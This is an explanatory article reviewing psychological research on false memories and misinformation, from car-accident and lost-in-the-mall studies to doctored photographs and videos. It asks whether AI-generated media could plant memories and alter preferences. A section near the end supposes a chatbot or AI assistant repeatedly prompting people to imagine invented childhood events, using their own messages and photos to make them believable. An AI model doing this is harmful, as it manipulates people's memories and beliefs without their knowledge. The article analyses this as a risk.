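# Can AI-generated immersive experiences implant false memories and change what people want?

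## How remembering works and what counts as a false memory

A false memory is a recollection of an event or detail that did not occur, or that differs materially from what occurred. For about half a century, psychologists have studied how leading questions, suggestion and altered pictures produce false memories. Generative AI, which makes images, video, speech and text on request, now lets almost anyone cheaply produce the same kinds of material about particular people. People also rely on memory when deciding what they like and what to do, so changing a memory may also change their preferences.

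In a hypothetical case, a mother films her son's birthday party on a grey July afternoon. That evening she runs the clip through an editing app, which brightens the sky and adds sunlight to the lawn. The family watches the clip every year, and nobody thinks about the edit. Five years later she tells a friend how lucky they were with the weather, and she can picture the sun on the grass. She isn't lying, and her memory is working much as anyone's does. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same sequence, in which a person uses AI to make a picture or video look happier, returns to it later without recalling the edit, and ends up with a false memory of the event.

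### Recall as reconstruction

Her mistake makes sense if people reconstruct events when they remember them, rather than replaying a recording. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a comparison of human and animal memory, the human mind stores the features of an event separately and recombines them at recall. In a classic demonstration, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people reproduce drawings and stories, including one called "War of the Ghosts", and the material changed as they reproduced it. *Competitive Trace Theory*, a paper on the brain's memory system, credits him with showing that a memory can change each time it is retrieved.

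People often fill gaps in memory with what they expect. In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe an experiment in which people waited briefly in an office and later tended to remember books there, though it had none. They were likely to forget a skull that was in the office. In another experiment, people who heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remembered hearing that he broke it.

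Errors of this sort may be a side effect of a useful process. According to *Defending the narrative self*, the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis argue that people interpret and update an event as they rebuild it in memory, in ways that help them with present needs. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026), in *The active construction of past episodes*, have since turned the constructive view into a mathematical model of how recall could work, but they report no new experiment.

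### Judging where a memory came from

If recall assembles pieces, they can come from the party, the clip, a relative's story or a daydream. Source monitoring is the process of judging where a mental image or thought came from. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the framework that most later work on false memory relies on in *Source Monitoring*. It starts from the claim that memories carry no label of origin, so people have to infer the origin from what the memory is like. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no picture may attribute it to the radio.

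Johnson and Mitchell describe how this inference works. Some features of an event come to mind, such as a place, a colour, a face or a feeling, and the person compares them with what she expects of things seen, imagined or heard from others. In everyday remembering, she usually does this quickly and without noticing. When a mistake would have serious consequences, she may slow down and look for further evidence. For example, she may have a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, but reject it once she recalls that Frank was out of town.

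Vividness is one cue people use to judge whether a memory is real. Events that people perceive tend to leave more sensory detail than events they imagine, so a sharp image suggests something really seen. This is a sound rule of thumb, and people on average rate false memories as less detailed than true ones. But the two ranges overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Video causes a further difficulty because people really do perceive what it shows, as the mother did when she saw sunlight on that lawn on a screen.

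Context, meaning the where and when of a memory, helps people identify its source until two sources share a setting. In *Remembering a Virtual Museum Tour*, Daviddi, Mastroberardino and colleagues (2022) had 26 people explore galleries of the Louvre on a computer screen, each opening 120 artworks. Two hours later the researchers showed them half of those works again, following each with a similar work from outside the museum and asking whether it could belong to the same exhibition. The next day participants wrongly placed 35% of these outside works in their tour, compared with 13% of outside works they had never seen. They correctly recognized the works but misremembered where they had seen them, an error psychologists call source confusion. A strong memory of the tour did not prevent this, since the outside works that people accepted had tended to follow works they relived more vividly.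 The size of that difference in vividness is unclear because the paper reports an average of 0.7 for one group on a scale whose lowest score is 1.

A third cue is mental effort. Imagining something takes effort, which a person may later remember. If a remembered image carries no trace of that effort, it seems to have come from outside. This cue fails when a thought comes to mind without effort. People who hear a list containing *thread*, *haystack* and *sharp* can later misremember hearing *needle*, presumably because the word came to mind by itself as they listened. The cue also fails with an edited clip, because the viewer is shown the image and has no effort of imagining it to remember.

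People also use plausibility as a cue. They reject images that clash with what they know, and they do not start searching for memories of a suggested event until they find it at least slightly plausible, as Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*. An elephant on the lawn would have made the mother check the original file, but sunshine in July did not. Judging plausibility therefore helps people catch wild errors but not modest ones, and photo filters mostly make modest changes.

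Johnson and Mitchell stress that correct and mistaken attributions arise through the same mechanisms. If so, we have no reason to expect a mistaken attribution to feel different from a correct one.

### The car-accident experiments

The misinformation effect is the change in what people report about an event after they encounter wrong information about it. The best-known demonstration is *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer at the University of Washington. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. The mean estimate was 31.8 miles per hour when students read that the cars "contacted" each other, 34.0 for "hit", 38.1 for "bumped", 39.3 for "collided" and 40.8 for "smashed". The true speed had little effect. Four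 of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for the crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40.

Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The verb might have changed how students remembered the crash, or it might have changed only their answers. In the second case, a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph would say 40 after hearing "smashed", but her memory of the crash would be unchanged.

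Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to investigate this difference. They showed 150 students a film with a four-second crash. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, fifty answered the "hit" question, and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered ten new questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group that wasn't asked about speed. The verb also made a difference among students who had given similar speed estimates, so it seems to have done more than raise those estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people perceive during an event and what they learn afterwards merge over time, until they can no longer tell which source a detail came from.

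The result is suggestive, but the effect is smaller than its fame implies. Thirty-four of the fifty "smashed" students correctly said they had seen no glass. Six students in the comparison group reported glass without any prompting, so the verb could account for only about ten of the sixteen "yes" answers in the "smashed" group. Those answers also don't show whether a student pictured glass on the road or reasoned that a smash must have produced some.

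Hundreds of studies followed, most of them in three stages: people witness an event, receive wrong information about it, and then try to recall the original. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews what makes the effect stronger. People accept wrong information more easily after a long delay, probably because their memory has faded and they don't notice the discrepancy. In one experiment with a film of a burglary, three exposures to the misinformation had a stronger effect than one, and the effect was stronger still when the exposures came through different channels. A family clip that comes out every year combines long delay with repetition. Even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who recall their own past in extraordinary detail, accepted misinformation as often as everyone else.

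### Why a wrong answer may leave the memory intact

Loftus and Palmer's worry that people's answers can change without their memories changing applies to the whole three-stage design. Suppose 100 people watch a film with a stop sign in it, and 60 of them notice the sign. Asked later whether it was a stop sign or a yield sign, those 60 answer correctly and the other 40 guess, so about 80 get it right. Another 100 people watch the same film and then read a summary that mentions a yield sign. The 60 who noticed the stop sign still remember it and answer correctly, but the 40 who didn't notice it choose "yield" because of the summary. Accuracy is 60% in this group, compared with about 80% in the first, even though nobody's memory of the stop sign was lost or altered.

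People can also get the same score for other reasons. Some may remember both signs but go with the summary because they assume the experimenter knows better. Some may have guessed which answer the experimenter wants. Others may no longer be able to recall the sign they saw, or may now picture the wrong one. The term "misinformation effect" covers all of these cases, and their proportions probably differ from study to study.

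Someone who never noticed any sign, but reads about a yield sign and later sees it in her mind's eye, has a false memory even though she had no original memory to overwrite. Whether an old memory was altered is therefore a separate question from whether the person now has a false one. The first question matters most for repair, because a correction can draw on the original memory if it survives.

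### Detail errors, false beliefs and false memories

Suppose the mother's app had gone further and added a puppet show that never happened to the video of the garden. Asked whether the puppets stood by the fence or by the shed, she might say "the fence", which is a wrong answer about a detail and could be a guess. She might accept that there was a puppet show because it is in the video, without any experience of remembering it. This is a false belief. Or she might recall sitting on the damp grass, the squeak of the crocodile's voice and her son hiding behind her. This is a rich false memory, and it contains things the video never showed.

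Scoboria and colleagues base the distinction on two components of remembering: recollection, the experience of mentally reliving an event, and belief in occurrence, the conviction that it happened. Everyone believes in their own birth, for example, without recollecting it. People can also keep recollecting an event after they stop believing it happened. In *Nonbelieved Memories in The False Memory Archive*, Bogaard, Wade and colleagues (2019) coded 500 reports that members of the public had sent to an art project about false memories, and 53.4% were of this kind. People who send in such reports already suspect their memories, so the figure doesn't show how common the experience is in general.

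Telling these states apart in an experiment is harder than it sounds. "I remember" will not do as a test, Scoboria and colleagues argue, any more than "I confess" proves that a suspect believes in his own guilt, because people may say it to oblige the researcher. Their own scheme for reading interview transcripts looks at seven things:

- whether the person claims to remember
- whether they accept the suggested event
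- whether they add details beyond the suggestion
- whether they describe mental images
- whether the account hangs together
- whether it shows emotion
- whether they avoid rejecting the event

Added details carry particular weight, since someone who is merely going along has little reason to invent them.

A study's reported rate of false memories can depend heavily on whether it separates believing an event happened from remembering it. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) asked 294 people which childhood events on a list had happened to them. A week later, the researchers told participants that they had each confirmed five events, including one they had in fact denied. Forty-four people now believed the denied event had happened, and another ten reported remembering it. So 18.4% made a false report, but only 3.4% reported a false memory. *Face/Off* (Murphy,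 Ching and colleagues, 2023), a study of invented film remakes, counted participants as remembering a remake if they ticked "I've never seen this film, but I've heard of it". Its average false memory rate of 49% therefore includes people who at most believed that the film existed. Such differences probably help explain why published rates for planting whole childhood events range from 0% to 65%.

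A result about one type of false memory does not automatically apply to another. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* notes that the tendencies to falsely remember a word from a list, a detail of a witnessed event and a whole invented event correlate only very weakly. Someone who can be misled about a detail may therefore be quite hard to persuade that an entire invented event happened.

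### What a preference is

A preference is a person's ranking of options, which others infer from her choices, ratings or statements. These can imply different rankings. Suppose the mother keeps both versions of the party clip. She always plays the sunny edit, but when the app asks her to rate the two, she gives each five stars. When her son asks which copy he should keep for his own children, she thinks about it and picks the grey original, because it shows the day as it was. A company that logged only plays would conclude, with good evidence, that she prefers the edit.

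A false memory can reverse her choice without changing what she values. If she has forgotten the edit, she may hand over the sunny copy for the same reason, that she believes it shows how the day was.

Murphy and colleagues offer a loose real-life parallel. Many of their participants remembered a fake remake as better than the original film, yet most were uncomfortable with using AI to recast films. These views are compatible, since one is about a particular film and the other about a technology. But anyone who inferred people's wishes about AI recasting from their film ratings would have been wrong.

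### The media at issue

Four kinds of AI media matter here. The most ordinary is the edited photograph. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that phone software can already combine the best parts of several shots or remove bystanders, sometimes as the picture is taken, so an unedited original may never exist. The second is generated video, which includes animated stills and deepfakes, in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people guard against outright fabrications more than against slight changes to their own pictures. The third is conversation. A chatbot can ask leading questions, much as Loftus and Palmer did, and can adapt each question to the previous answer. The fourth is the interactive simulated place, which people enter through a headset or a screen and where they may feel a sense of presence, the feeling of being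 inside it. On the source-monitoring account, these media should differ in the cues they supply. A photograph gives visual detail, a video adds movement and sound, and a simulated place can also leave people with memories of where they stood and what they did.

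## Planting a whole childhood event by suggestion and imagination

The first experiments that led people to remember a whole event that never happened relied on a short written story, a relative's word and a few conversations. Psychologists call them implantation studies. Because they didn't use pictures, chatbots or headsets, their results give a baseline for judging what those media add.

The method grew out of a dispute about psychotherapy. In the early 1990s, some psychologists feared that therapists who looked for forgotten childhood abuse were suggesting it to patients, who then came to remember it. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could create a memory of a whole event. They used an event much milder than abuse, getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five.

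### How researchers plant a memory

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with more people, after publishing their methods and planned analyses. First, an older relative of each participant, usually a parent, described some real events from the participant's childhood, leaving out traumatic ones and stories the family often told. The relative also said where the family used to shop, who went along and which shops the child would have liked.

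The researchers then asked each participant's relative whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre or department store. They dropped anyone whose relative said yes, or said no without much confidence. This removed 63 people, about a third of those who had started.

For everyone else, the researchers wrote a false story using details from the participant's own family. In one, a five-year-old goes to Dunnes Stores in Charleville with her mother, runs ahead to the sweets aisle and gets lost. She cries until an elderly lady helps her back to her mother, then picks out a bar of chocolate. Participants read the false story third in a set of four, believing that their relative had supplied all of them. For each event, they wrote down what they remembered or wrote that they didn't remember it.

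An interviewer who knew nothing about the participant's childhood then held two video interviews, one to two weeks apart. The interviewer was friendly but pressed for detail, suggested that more might come back with some thought, and encouraged people who remembered nothing to imagine how the event might have happened. One participant recalled nothing in the first interview, but in the second she described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

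At the end, the interviewer asked whether participants remembered each event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. They learned only then that one story was false. This debriefing worked for the great majority, according to *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review written for expert witnesses.

Team members who had not conducted the interview then read each transcript and judged whether it showed a full memory of the false event, a partial one or none. A memory counted as partial if the participant remembered some element of the event, however small, but not if they only speculated about it.

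### The original result and the replication

Loftus and Pickrell judged that six of their 24 participants (25%) remembered getting lost. They offered this as proof that such memories can exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

Murphy and colleagues judged that 43 of 123 participants (35%) had a false memory by the second interview, up from 15% in the written survey and 19% in the first interview. In the 1995 study, the rate stayed roughly level. Murphy's team suspects that their rate rose because their interviewers encouraged participants to imagine the event.

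The participants themselves reported fewer memories. Only 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it. Their answers also suggest that the interviews had less effect. Of the 105 people who showed no memory of the event in the written survey at the start, nine said at the end that they remembered it. Ten of the 18 who had shown a memory in that survey no longer claimed to remember the event.

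The false memories were also weaker than real ones. Participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for true events. When the interviewer revealed that one story was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. Some may have done so by elimination, since many of the true stories were well known in the family.

Outsiders were easier to convince than the people interviewed. The researchers gave extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 Irish adults, who read them as jurors might, with no warning that any event was false. The readers thought the speaker was remembering the event in 39% of cases, though only 12% of these speakers said they remembered it. Even when speakers said they neither remembered the event nor believed it had happened, readers judged that it had happened 58% of the time.

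The 52% who believed without remembering are the largest group, but they are weak evidence of suggestibility. A person whose mother tells her she once got lost in a shop has good reason to believe it, because mothers usually know and children often get lost. The researchers passed on a lie through a trustworthy source, so it would be odd if most people had rejected it.

### How the counting rule changes the rate

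The same 123 people can yield very different headline figures.

| Who counts as having been misled | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| People whom coders judged to have a full false memory | 8% |
| People who said they remembered the event | 14% |
| People whom coders judged to have a full or partial false memory | 35% |
| People who said they remembered the event or believed it happened | 66% |

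Trained coders also found the judgement hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 between two coders reading the same transcript and 0.46 between coders and participants.

Published studies had used such different rules for counting false memories that Scoboria and colleagues rescored the original transcripts. New raters applied their seven-part scheme to the final interviews of 423 people from eight published studies. In most of these studies, the suggested event was a hot-air balloon ride, trouble with a teacher or a spilled punch bowl at a wedding. A report counted as a false memory only if it showed at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery and some detail that the researchers had not supplied.

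By this rule, 30.4% of people had a false memory. Another 23% accepted the event to some degree without appearing to remember it. About 10% described vivid images of the event but said they had no memory of it, and the remaining 36% showed no sign of accepting the story. Under a stricter rule, which required moderate rather than minimal imagery and added detail, about 22% had a false memory.

The 30.4% figure is more trustworthy than an average of published rates, but it is still an average across different procedures. It includes comparison groups in which the original researchers expected few false memories. It also leaves out unpublished studies, which may have had weaker results, and four published studies whose transcripts no longer existed, including Loftus and Pickrell's.

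In 2015 the psychologists Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students came to remember committing a crime as teenagers after the researchers suggested they had. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) objected that this figure counted beliefs as well as memories. According to Drouin and colleagues, Wade's team got 30% and 26% when they applied two established coding schemes to the same data.

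### Are these memories, and are they false?

The British psychologists Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, the most persistent critics of the implantation studies, reviewed 22 sets of implantation data in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016). On average, 47% of participants reported something that resembled remembering, including vague images and speculation. The average was 25% in studies that excluded images participants did not take for memories, and 15% in studies that also looked for confidence that the memory was real. These averages come from different groups of studies, so the drop from 47% to 15% partly reflects which studies used which criterion. But the rate also fell within single studies that reported both a broad and a strict figure, from 56% to 26% in one and from 23% to 3% in another.

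Studies that told participants to imagine the event had higher false-memory rates than studies that didn't (46% against 27%). But participants in both kinds of study gave similarly low ratings of how well they remembered the event and how strongly they believed it had happened. Brewin and Andrews suspect that some coders mistook descriptions of what participants had just been asked to imagine for memories.

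Scoboria and colleagues replied that the review treated 15% as a universal limit, when the rate depends on what researchers do. In their data, the rate reached 46% when the story included personal details, researchers told people to imagine the event, and no photograph showed it. Doctored photographs, which are also the subject of separate research, were associated with somewhat lower rates in this data.

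Scoboria and colleagues are right that rates can exceed the average. But their 46% figure comes from coders' judgements of people who had been told to imagine the event, and Brewin and Andrews expect coders to misjudge such people. Two features of the recoding reduce this concern but don't remove it. The raters did not count anyone who said at the end that they had no memory of the event. People in the two strongest categories also rated their own sense of reliving the event much higher than people with no memory did.

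In 2024 the critics Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, used the Irish replication's public transcripts to check the 43 reports that coders had judged to be false memories. They compared each report with six details of the suggested story, such as crying, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six. They also found that 20% of those judged to have a full memory, and 58% of those judged to have a partial one, did not recall being lost.

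Andrews and Brewin also asked whether some of the reports were true. According to Drouin and colleagues, about half of the 43 people described having been lost at some other time or place, compared with only about a fifth of the other participants. The suggested story may have reminded some people of a real incident, which coders then recorded as a false memory. After excluding such cases and people who didn't recall being lost, Andrews and Brewin put the rate of false memories as low as 4%.

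Two replies appeared in 2025. In *Still Lost in the Mall*, Wade, Loftus and colleagues argued that real memories also lose details and pick up wrong ones, so we should not expect false ones to match the suggested story point by point. They added that a false memory may well contain pieces of real experience. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene objected to the list of six details, which included the child's age. Nobody with a full memory mentioned the age, perhaps because people don't usually do so when telling such a story. The count also gave minor details as much weight as being lost. They think there is no single rate to find, and that even a rate of 4% would matter in court.

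The reply about real fragments works only in some cases. Suppose a woman was lost at a street market when she was seven. If she now remembers it happening in Dunnes Stores at five, with an elderly lady, the suggestion has given her a false memory. If she tells the interviewer about the market, her memory is true and the coder was wrong to count it as false. The 43 reports probably include both kinds, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart from the transcripts. The replication also had no comparison group that talked about childhood shopping trips without hearing the false story, so nobody knows how many people would have told a story about being lost anyway. A third of the relatives could not rule out that the participant had really been lost.

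Rarer events are less open to this objection, because few people have spilled punch on the bride's parents at a wedding. In 1996 the psychologists Ira Hyman and Joel Pentland suggested to 65 students that they had done this. According to Brewin and Andrews' review, 25% of those who used guided imagery formed a clear memory of the event, compared with 9% of those who only thought about it.

Even allowing for the criticism, the evidence supports the claim that suggestion can plant a memory of a whole event. But it doesn't support a general rate of a quarter or a third of people, because most of those memories are fragmentary and some may be true. If we count only memories that the person herself recognises as memories, a reasonable guess is that a few sessions about an ordinary childhood event would plant one in about 10% of people, though the rate could easily be half or double that.

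### Imagination inflation

Imagining an event can raise people's confidence that it happened, even when nobody tells them it did. Maryanne Garry, Loftus and two colleagues named this effect imagination inflation in 1996. In these studies, people rate how likely it is that various events happened to them in childhood, such as breaking a window with a hand, on a scale from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Later they vividly imagine some of the events they had rated unlikely, then rate the whole list again.

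Garry and colleagues tested 38 students. The students' confidence that an unlikely childhood event had happened to them rose for 34% of the events they had imagined and 25% of those they hadn't. It rarely jumped to complete certainty, doing so for six of 112 imagined events and two of 119 others.

Later work has found the same pattern, and the effect is small. Brewin and Andrews found 17 sets of data with a sound statistical test, and 11 of them showed a significant effect. In 13 of the 14 that reported average ratings before and after, the average rose by at most one point more with imagining than in the comparison condition, and it stayed in the lower half of the scale. So most people still thought the event had probably not happened, but they were a little less sure.

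Something other than imagining might have caused part of this small rise. Researchers pick events with low initial ratings, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people rate the events again. But ratings of events that people had not imagined fell about as often as they rose, so drift probably explains little. Imagining an event might also bring back a real memory of it. This looks likely in the one study with a large effect, where ratings rose from about 2 to 5.5. Its events included giving someone a present for no special reason, which almost everyone has done. To exclude real memories, the psychologists Giuliana Mazzoni and Amina Memon had people imagine undergoing a medical procedure that doctors in their country had never used. People's confidence that it had happened to them still rose, but by less than half a point.

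Imagination alone therefore has little effect. In a related group of experiments, researchers tell people that a computer program or a psychotherapist has concluded from their answers that a certain event probably happened to them. Brewin and Andrews compared 19 data sets from such experiments. In eight of them, the largest rise in belief was more than two points, and six of those eight combined the false feedback with guided imagery. Only one of the other 11 did. The studies also differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the source-monitoring account, in which the feedback makes the event plausible and imagining it supplies the mental images.

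### What an automated system could supply

Repetition and prompts to imagine the event would be the easiest parts to automate. A chatbot can bring up the same event every week and ask who was there and what the weather was like. In Hyman's first punch-bowl study, which also used two other invented accidents, nobody recalled the false event in the first interview, but 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. The Irish participants' own answers suggest a smaller gain from repeated sessions.

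Scoboria and colleagues found false memories in 40% of people when the suggested story included details from their own lives, such as a real teacher's name, and in 24% when it didn't. The researchers had to get these details from a relative. An AI assistant with access to someone's messages and photographs would already have many of them, so it could add them to a story with little effort.

It could also use this material to choose a believable event, which people are more likely to falsely remember. When the psychologist Kathy Pezdek and colleagues suggested religious events to 51 students, 22% remembered a plausible one and 6% an implausible one. In a smaller study of 20 people, 15% remembered a suggested event of getting lost in a mall, and none remembered a suggested enema.

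Participants accepted the story because they thought it came from their mother, who had been there, whereas no AI system witnessed their childhood. The experiments with false verdicts suggest that people give some weight to what a program tells them, since belief usually rose, but the average rarely passed the middle of the scale. An AI system could partly make up for not having been there by repeating a relative's mistake, or by citing a family photograph or message that it has misread.

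An automated system would also have less control than researchers over whom people talk to. Murphy and colleagues asked participants and relatives not to discuss the events until the study was over. Outside a laboratory, people who doubt a story about their childhood can ask a relative. That is a better safeguard than judging how vivid the memory is, but it isn't perfect. Four of the Irish participants talked to their relative about the mall event during the study, and two of them still said at the end that they believed it had happened.

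## Doctored photographs and videos before generative AI

In the mall experiments, people learned about the false event only through words. A picture could strengthen the suggestion in two ways. People might treat it as proof that the event happened, and so stop worrying that they can't remember it. Or they might use details from it, such as a face, a room or a coat, to imagine the event, and later mistake what they imagined for a memory.

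If pictures implant false memories because people take them as proof, a fake must look convincing, and a photograph that doesn't show the event should have little effect. If they do so by helping people imagine the event, a genuine photograph of the people involved could have as much effect as a forgery, and even an obvious fake could have some. Psychologists began testing both ideas in the early 2000s, using Photoshop and ordinary video-editing software.

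### The balloon ride

In 2002 Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and two colleagues published the first experiment on whether a doctored photograph could create a false childhood memory. They recruited 20 students in New Zealand through relatives, who supplied childhood photographs and confirmed that the student had never been up in a hot-air balloon. The researchers pasted the student, as a young child, and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon ride. Students saw this picture among three real ones, with no written story. The researchers interviewed them three times over one to two weeks and encouraged them to imagine the event, much as in the mall studies.

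None of the 20 participants remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. By the end of the first interview 7 reported some memory of it, and by the third interview 10 did. One student began by saying "no memory whatsoever", but by the third interview described a $10 ride at the local school, probably on a Saturday, with their mother on the ground taking the photo.

Raters judged only four of the ten memories behind the 50% rate to be clear. The six students with partial memories were on average just 25% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 67% for those with clear memories and 91% for real events that students recalled. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%. A fluke is less likely given a Scandinavian replication by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood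 Events*, in which nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event. A bigger problem with the original study is that everyone saw the fake photo and tried to imagine the ride, so we can't tell how many would have remembered it without the picture.

Judging by the students' accounts, the photograph seems to have convinced them that there was a memory to find, and they supplied most of it themselves. On average, less than 30% of what they said about the ride described anything visible in the photograph. They often remarked that the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it.

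### Forty-five words against a photograph

In 2005 Garry and Wade compared the doctored photograph with a short text. Some people saw the photograph of themselves in the balloon. Others read about 45 words saying they had gone up with a relative, but not far, because ropes held the balloon to the ground. Both groups spent a week trying to remember the ride, and those who read the description were more likely to report false memories of it. The experiment also produced a false-memory rate of 81%, the highest among 13 implantation studies listed in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories* (Wade, Garry and colleagues, 2010), but that rate includes people who described mental images without claiming to remember anything.

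Garry and Wade suspected that a description leaves people freer to imagine the event, because a reader can picture whatever balloon, weather and companions come easily to mind, whereas a photograph fixes these details. A doctored photograph may also contain a sign that it is fake, such as a pose that the person recognises from another family picture.

It isn't certain that text has an advantage. Garry and Wade's descriptions named the participant's home town, and such personal details make false memories more likely. In the 2010 experiment, Wade and colleagues left the town out. They gave 53 people both the description and the photograph, a few days apart, and varied which came first. At the first interview, when each person had seen only one of the two, the description no longer produced more false reports than the photograph. By the end of the week, people who had started with the description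 were giving more false reports, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

In that experiment, about half of those who began with the description, 13 people, later noticed that the photograph didn't match what they had imagined. One had pictured a smaller, more closed basket, and another didn't remember so many people being in it. Six of the 13 still reported a memory of the ride, and three more reported images of it. They apparently took the photograph as confirming the ride and disregarded the details that didn't fit.

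The cautious conclusion is that a doctored photograph of yourself in a balloon is no better at planting the false memory than two sentences of text. This counts against the idea that photographs have a special power as proof. Apparent proof may still have helped plant the memory, because participants believed the text came from their family and so had reason to trust it too.

### A genuine photograph of something else

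Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *True Photographs and False Memories*, used unaltered photographs. They told 45 students about three events from their school days, two of them real. In the false one, which included the teacher's real name, the student and a friend had put Slime, a brightly coloured jelly-like toy, in their teacher's desk in first or second grade, and had to sit facing a wall for half an hour. The researchers also gave 23 randomly chosen students their class photograph from that year, which showed their classmates and teacher but not the prank.

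A week later, judges who didn't know which students had the photograph decided that 65% of those with it and 23% of those without it remembered the prank. Including students who described images but didn't seem to be remembering, the rates were 78% and 45%. Students judged to remember the prank reported reliving it about as strongly as real events from later grades, and being about as confident that it had happened. In the Irish mall study, by contrast, false memories were much weaker than real ones.

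This is the best evidence that pictures help people imagine an event. A class photograph shows what the teacher looked like and who the accomplice might have been, which few adults can recall from first grade, although it doesn't show that anyone put Slime in a desk. Lindsay and colleagues suggested that students used the photograph to speculate about the prank, and then blended the faces with what they imagined. Students who had the photograph don't seem to have tried harder to remember, since both groups reported practising about six times during the week.

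They also suggested that the photograph lent the story some authority, which is possible even though the photograph proved nothing. According to *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (Nash, 2018), people more often judge a trivia claim to be true when a related photograph appears beside it, even if the photograph doesn't show whether the claim is correct. Strange, Garry and colleagues found that such photographs can also lead people to remember news headlines that never appeared. Lindsay's experiment can't separate this added credibility from the photograph's help with imagining. It was also small, and the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable until the second session.

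### Videos of what people did two days ago

People should be harder to fool about something they did this week than about first grade, much of which they expect to have forgotten. To test this, Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009), in *Digitally manipulating memory*, had people copy simple actions and later watch doctored videos suggesting that they had performed others too. Participants also imagined performing some of these extra actions, as well as some that the video didn't show. Two weeks later, the video alone or imagination alone was often enough to distort their beliefs and memories. The two together had an effect at least as large as the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the video did more than help people imagine.

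In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012), a researcher and a participant sat facing each other on camera, and the participant copied 26 of the researcher's actions one by one. After the participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions, such as saluting or clicking his fingers, and combined this footage with shots of the participant watching. Two days later, 20 participants saw the two fake clips among ten real ones and rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they remembered performing each action. The average was 5.8 for the fake actions, 7.3 for comparable actions that they had performed, and 2.3 for actions that they had neither performed nor seen in the video. Some of this apparent remembering persisted after participants learned which clips were fake, even when they no longer believed they had performed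 the actions.

These clips showed the participant watching someone else salute, but never showed the participant saluting. Participants had copied every action they watched, so they could infer that they must have saluted too, but any sense of having raised their own arm came from something other than the clips.

The most direct test of the two explanations used the same trick. Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009), in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, showed each of 60 people one of three videos. The first appeared to show the participant watching the researcher perform the extra actions. The second was the same footage with the participant's half of the screen blacked out. The third showed a stranger performing the actions in a different room. If the video works as proof, the first should have by far the strongest effect. If it works by supplying matching images, the videos with the familiar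 researcher and room should have a stronger effect than the one with the stranger.

The video that included the participant had by far the largest effect on belief and memory. The video of the researcher alone had no more effect than the video of the stranger, though both still raised ratings a little. Nash and colleagues concluded that credible proof was the main cause. They attributed the smaller effect of the other two videos to familiarity. In their account, saluting comes to mind easily when people have just seen someone salute, and some take this ease as a sign that they did it themselves.

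One objection is that seeing yourself in a video helps you picture yourself acting. Nash and colleagues replied that this would also have raised ratings for actions missing from the video, and they had subtracted those ratings. Their reply addresses a general boost to imagination, but seeing yourself next to someone saluting could still make it easier to picture yourself saluting. The simpler explanation is still that people took the video as proof. Nash and colleagues acknowledge that proof may matter less for events further in the past, because people have more gaps in their memory to fill.

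### False confessions and false testimony

Doctored video can also change what people are willing to sign or admit. In Nash and Wade's experiments for *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (2009), people answered quiz questions on a computer, taking play money from a bank when they were right and returning it when they were wrong. The researchers later accused them of taking money they should have returned. Half were told that video evidence existed, and the other half saw the video, in which a red cross had been edited over the green tick on the monitor. *Time to rewrite your autobiography?* (Wade and Laney, 2008) reports that almost everyone who saw the video confessed, and over 70% also told someone secretly working with the researchers that they had made the mistake. This second admission suggests that they believed they had done it, but they needn't have remembered doing it, because anyone might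 take money by mistake during a long quiz and fail to notice.

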